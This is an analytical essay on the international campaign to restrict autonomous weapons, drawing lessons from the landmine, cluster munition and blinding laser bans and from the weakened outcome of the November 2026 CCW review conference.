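Better technology could weaken the first half of this. In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, said that an automated weapon's ability to discriminate would depend entirely on its sensors and programming, and that such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties. Horowitz and Macdonald add that machines do not get tired or want revenge. The campaign's April 2025 policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cautiously said that these systems would "likely face challenges" in distinguishing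 civilians, "at least in the near future". That claim supports restricting the weapons now, but not banning them permanently.

Technical improvements pose a difficulty for the campaign against autonomous weapons that self-destructing mines did not pose for the landmine campaign. A self-destructing mine, while live, was no better than any other mine at telling civilians from soldiers. Better image recognition would help autonomous weapons make this distinction, an ability that campaigners say these weapons lack.

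Some lawyers object, less convincingly, that a new treaty would add nothing because weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants are already illegal. Landmine campaigners also thought that mines broke existing law, but they still needed a treaty because governments disagreed.

The second rule provides a stronger graft. A commander who launches a weapon to search a city for several days is in much the same position as one who lays a mine, because he does not know who will be there when it attacks. Better recognition software would not entirely solve this, because he would still be approving an attack without knowing its circumstances. But if the weapon searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, he knows roughly what it will find. So the argument supports limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons operate, and a complete ban only on those that nobody can limit this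 way.

### Armies that want the weapon

Price's fourth technique, reversing the burden of proof, worked for mines partly because retired generals said publicly that armies did not need them. Autonomous weapons may be much more useful. Horowitz and Macdonald suggest that they could defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than a person in air and naval combat, and keep working when an enemy cuts their radio links. Working without a radio link is an immediate advantage in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's drones. A state may also fear losing to an enemy that has autonomous weapons when it has none, which was rarely a serious worry with mines.

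Battlefield use of autonomous weapons helps the campaign by making the danger more believable, but it also hurts the campaign by showing armies what the weapons can do for them. The AI researchers who have supported the campaign can testify that the systems are unreliable, but they are less well placed than generals to say whether an army can win without such weapons.

In the United States, the burden of proof has recently fallen on people who want limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Defense Department called for faster adoption of AI in a January memo. The memo apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The AI company Anthropic says it refused to let its products be used in fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary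 Pete Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk", and then signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which had accepted "any lawful use".

The campaigners' best response may be to ask militaries to justify specific kinds of autonomous weapons. A navy can have a strong case for a system that shoots down missiles by itself, but that case doesn't show that it needs software to select people as targets. Landmine campaigners insisted on a single rule for all antipersonnel mines, but they did not have to argue against every explosive.

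### Finding something to ban

Treaty negotiators also need to say which weapons they mean, which is difficult because the same weapon can be autonomous on one mission and remotely controlled on the next. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without an operator's approval. A later version, the Harop, can attack radars in this way or let an operator choose the target through a camera.

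The Mine Ban Treaty's obligation to destroy stocks would be hard to copy for autonomous weapons, because the forbidden part may be a software setting. An inspector can recognize a stock of mines, but could not tell from the outside of an army's Harop loitering munitions how it intends to use them.

Definitions also tend to cover too much or too little. If an autonomous weapon is one that finds and attacks targets automatically, militaries have had them for over 80 years. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of an American torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines in 1943. Horowitz and Macdonald note that Britain counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities, a definition that might have covered nothing in service. They also point out that governments agreed to ban mines before settling the definition, and they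 doubt that this order could work for a category as broad as autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots accepts that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon like landmines. It applies the term to any system that, after a person activates it, uses sensors to determine the specific target and the exact time and place of the attack. This definition treats autonomy as a way of using a weapon, which fits the Harop better than a list of forbidden models would.

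### A mine as a precedent

Price observed that a mine works with no operator present. Someone arms it and leaves, and a simple sensor later sets it off. A mine therefore nearly meets the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon, though it would be a very crude one.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids soldiers to rig a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, with a tripwire, but allows the same mine if a soldier fires it by command. So governments have already accepted, for one weapon, a rule that depends on whether a soldier or the victim triggers it.

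The case against antipersonnel mines rested on the harm they did to civilians, not on the absence of a human operator. Anti-vehicle mines also work unattended, and most of them are still legal. The civilian-harm argument is weaker against an autonomous drone, which usually runs out of fuel within hours and may be able to tell targets apart, as a mine cannot. The mine ban is therefore a good precedent for how to write a rule about autonomous weapons that attack people, but a weaker one for why governments should accept it.

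### The blinding laser ban

The ban on blinding lasers shows that campaigners do not always need existing victims to win a ban. Sweden and Switzerland proposed this one in 1986, when many governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on what lasers do to eyes and how people cope with sudden blindness. In 1994 it published a pamphlet that compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995 two laser weapons that could be used against people appeared on the market, which made the threat harder to dismiss. The United States then dropped its opposition, and governments adopted the ban that October.

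The negotiators also solved the problem of defining which lasers to ban. Armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so the protocol bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. A treaty can evidently forbid one use of a technology while allowing others.

Blinding lasers were an easier case, though. People could imagine going blind without having seen a laser injury, and the weapons had limited military value. Early bans on more useful weapons have done worse. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed continuing the ban, and within a few years armies were bombing from aircraft.

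### From a ban to human control

Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to rely less on the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, and to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. Better sensors would not remove this objection. They also suggested requiring human control instead of trying to define a banned weapon.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was already moving this way in 2019, when it included a duty to keep human control in a treaty proposal. Its *Campaigners Kit* (2020) still gave its goal as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had also broadened its legal case by appealing in 2018 to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that invokes "the principles of humanity" and public conscience where no treaty applies. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extended the argument to policing.

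The dignity argument is hard to confine to autonomous weapons, because an artillery shell cannot recognise its victim as a human being either, and gunners often cannot see the people they kill. Campaigners can answer that a person at least decides to fire the shell at a particular place and time, whereas a machine that classifies people makes the final selection itself. Many people share this intuition, but it is a less established basis for banning a weapon than protecting civilians or preventing unnecessary suffering.

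"Meaningful human control" is more practical, though Horowitz and Macdonald objected that people would just argue over what "meaningful" means instead. Stop Killer Robots has since said that the term requires operators to understand the system and its surroundings well enough, and to limit where and for how long it operates and what it may attack. Governments would still have to agree on how much understanding and what limits are enough, but they can negotiate these questions.

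The campaign's current proposal, set out in *Our policies*, would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that use sensors to target people, even under human control. Rules on design and use would cover the rest. The ICRC proposes a similar division. Although the Harpy is one of the best-known examples of a fully autonomous weapon, it would probably remain legal under the campaign's proposal because it attacks radars and its operators can limit its mission.

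Much of this proposal resembles the rules for mines that the landmine campaigners rejected. The amended mines protocol of 1996 also relied on limits on place and time, and the ICRC had found that armies rarely followed such rules in combat. Campaigners for human control need to explain why armies would follow similar limits this time, especially since outsiders would find compliance harder to check.

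The ban on weapons that target people is closer to what the landmine campaign won, because it would apply however carefully an army used the weapon. The Geneva talks left it out. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots supported the draft under discussion there as a basis for negotiations, but complained that states had not addressed antipersonnel systems.

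## Whether a treaty can work without the major military powers

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can keep negotiating in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia and the United States take part and can block any text they dislike. Or they can negotiate elsewhere, and probably end up with a treaty that neither country joins. Political scientists call moving to another forum a venue shift. The governments that wanted to ban landmines made this move in 1996, and their treaty is now old enough to show how much a ban achieves without the countries that have the largest armies.

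### What one objection can do

By custom, states decide on procedure as well as treaty texts by consensus. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda for a session on autonomous weapons, as its officials could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) reports that the dispute took up two of the five days and that delegates spent the other three in informal meetings. At the July session, most states wanted 20 days of talks the following year, but Russia and a few others objected, and the session ended without agreement on the number.

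Every party formally has the same power, but Human Rights Watch argues that small states often cannot risk using it because they would alienate allies they depend on. If so, a rule that treats all states alike mostly protects the strong ones.

### How the cluster munitions talks left the CCW

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later, as mines do. In 2003 the CCW parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. In 2006, a few months after Israel used them heavily in Lebanon, a group of states asked the CCW's review conference to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions. Several others refused, and on the last day Norway announced that it would start its own talks.

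This was risky because only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions at the conference. But 46 came to Oslo in February 2007 and agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Norway ran the talks jointly with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, but China, Russia and the United States did not take part.

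Norway had copied the design of the mine talks, including the declaration that states had to endorse before taking full part and the rule that disputed text could be decided by a two-thirds vote. In both cases one government led and a small group of others shared the work. Neither conference voted, but Human Rights Watch thinks the possibility of a vote made states more willing to compromise.

Its third example, the ban on nuclear weapons, is less encouraging. In 2016, 123 states voted in the UN General Assembly to negotiate a ban, and a conference adopted the treaty the next year with one vote against. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. Human Rights Watch correctly says that their absence removed opposition to ambitious provisions, but none of them has joined since, so the treaty has not taken any warheads out of service. The major powers probably want to keep autonomous weapons more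 than cluster munitions but less than nuclear weapons.

### Voting inside the CCW

Rosert would rather change the CCW than leave it. Consensus is only a custom, so a majority could call a vote instead. This would keep the talks inside the UN and let negotiators build on the text they already have. The majority would probably be large enough. Two thirds of the CCW's 128 parties is 86, and Stop Killer Robots reported 98 states in favor of a binding instrument halfway through the review conference of November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

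A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. If the majority outvoted Russia and the United States, both could decline to join, and the protocol would have much the same members as a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The majority would also have to overturn the custom of deciding by consensus, which some of its own members may want to keep for other subjects, against the opposition of states that are good at procedural obstruction.

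Carpenter and Human Rights Watch favour negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. Some governments worry that this would look like bad faith, but Human Rights Watch replies that talks elsewhere need not end the talks in Geneva. It adds that in 2019 the parties themselves called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which implies that there could be others. Some also doubt the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN, and Human Rights Watch replies that in 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members and the CCW only 126. This is a good answer about legitimacy, but it does not address the worry that the major military powers would stay out, because a treaty can have 164 members without including any of the three largest.

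In 2020, moving to another venue would probably have failed because about 30 states wanted a ban and no government had offered to lead. By the autumn of 2026, a ban had many more supporters, and they had a specific request.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW to spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons and to produce a draft that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). All of them except Panama had helped lead the talks on mines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

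The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

A clear majority supported a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text then got weaker, though Løvold supports a treaty. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning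 the draft still contained "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that "elaborate" was the compromise after some countries objected to the word "negotiate". Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any new rules will be legally binding. The article names Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

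Thöni called the deal a significant achievement, but Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down" and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse".

Under the previous mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), experts were only to "consider and formulate" a set of elements for an instrument. The parties have now agreed to write the instrument itself. The choice of verb matters less than the headlines suggest, since in 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which was completed five years later. The requirement to act "by consensus" is a bigger obstacle, because any party can still reject the result in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary.

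Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 announced their own talks as that year's CCW conference closed. No government is reported to have done so in November 2026. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider an outside process. Rauf thinks whether anyone launches one depends on how the talks of 2027 and 2028 go. That would give opponents a reason to let those talks make just enough progress to keep other states from starting an outside process.

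### Many supporters and no cascade

Stated support for rules on autonomous weapons has grown a great deal since 2020, but the figures people cite measure different things. The percentages below are shares of the UN's 193 members.

| Date | States | What the number counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 30 | CCW parties calling for a ban | 16% |
| September 2026 | 76 | States ready to negotiate from the text drafted in the CCW talks | 39% |
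| September 2026 | 130 | States that have ever expressed general support for a binding instrument | 67% |
| October 2026 | 163 | Votes for a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee | 84% |
| November 2026 | 98 | States supporting a binding instrument at the review conference | 51% |

The rise from 30 to 98 overstates the change, because the 30 wanted a ban while the 98 wanted binding rules of some kind. The 76 and the 130 come from Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots. The 163 states made the smallest commitment, asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Five states voted against and nine abstained, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The five were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

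Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a new norm at a third of all states, which is now 65. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2022, so support passed that point at least four years before the conference. Support for the mine ban grew rapidly soon after reaching a third of states, but support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has not.

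Part of the explanation is that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have had no treaty to adopt, whereas governments in 1997 had a mine ban treaty to sign and a date for signing it. In a forum that works by consensus, one determined opponent can block an agreement however many governments support it, so an undecided government loses little by waiting. The UN votes fit this explanation. The General Assembly's votes on a mine ban in December 1996 and on autonomous weapons thirty years later were about equally lopsided, but Canada had invited all governments to sign a mine ban treaty before the 1996 vote took place.

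The absence of Russia and the United States would matter more for a norm on autonomous weapons than it did for the mine ban, which Britain and France supported. Britain was among the states that opposed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2021. Support is also weaker among the states most involved in the talks. Of the 26 states that spoke most often in March 2026, Automated Decision Research found that 13 favoured a legal instrument, eight did not support one and five had not declared a position.

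If the problem is the forum, a government could set off the cascade by offering to host talks elsewhere. If the problem is the absence of the major military powers, the host would get a treaty quickly, but the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons would ignore it. The mine ban is the best available evidence on whether armies ignore a treaty their governments have not joined.

### What the mine ban achieved without the largest armies

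By 2022 the members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines and cleared hundreds of square kilometres of land, according to Human Rights Watch, and far fewer people were being injured each year. This happened without China, Russia and the United States, which were among the 33 states outside the treaty.

Bower (2015), in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that the treaty also changed how non-members behaved. The United States, for example, refused to sign but behaved in most respects like a member for two decades. Its forces used hardly any antipersonnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 President Obama gave them up everywhere except Korea. A realist would reply that the United States was fighting weaker enemies during those years and had little need of mines.

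American policy since then supports the realist argument. President Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to Biden's limits. The norm has some influence on the American government, but an ally could not plan its defence around it because the next president can drop it.

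Price warned in 1998 that the norm still awaited "the test of war". It had already failed one such test in Angola before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought a much larger one. Russia has laid antipersonnel mines there on a huge scale. *Landmine Monitor 2025* counted 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024, more than in any year since 2020. Russia and Myanmar, which had never joined the treaty, did much of the new mine-laying.

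### Five members leave

The war also changed the minds of some members. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave, for similar reasons.

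The three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so all five had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

Ukraine could not withdraw from the landmine treaty while fighting Russia, because a member that gives notice during a war stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, noting that Russia had never joined and was using mines against it. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

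The rule about wartime may have sped up the other withdrawals. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war has to leave the treaty while it is still at peace. So the five withdrawals show that these countries no longer wanted to rule out laying mines, but not that they were about to do so.

On one reading, the norm held only while it was easy to follow. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, and five of them left the treaty within months of each other. None of the five had joined the treaty before 2003, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, long after the campaign had succeeded. One would expect this from Price's distinction between persuasion and emulation, since a government that joined to avoid standing out has less reason to stay once its neighbours start to leave.

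On the other reading, the norm still binds nearly all the treaty's members. The five states that withdrew were about 3 per cent of the membership, and some 160 remain. The best evidence for this reading is Norway, which hosted the conference that agreed the treaty in 1997 and decided to stay, while the other five NATO members bordering Russia withdrew. Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, however, so it may give up less by staying than Finland would have.

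Both readings are accurate, but they describe different groups of states. Most of the 160 members are unlikely to fight a war in which antipersonnel mines would help them much, so their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do under threat. The treaty is valuable to them because it gets old mines out of the ground and keeps new ones from spreading. Most of the members that expected to need the mines left the treaty.

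That second group is more relevant to autonomous weapons. Mines became more attractive to a handful of states along one border, but any state whose enemy can jam its radio links has a reason to want weapons that work without them. A treaty without the major powers could still restrain the many countries that buy weapons instead of designing them, and exporters might be less willing to sell weapons that most of their customers had renounced. The treaty would be much less likely to restrain an army that was losing.
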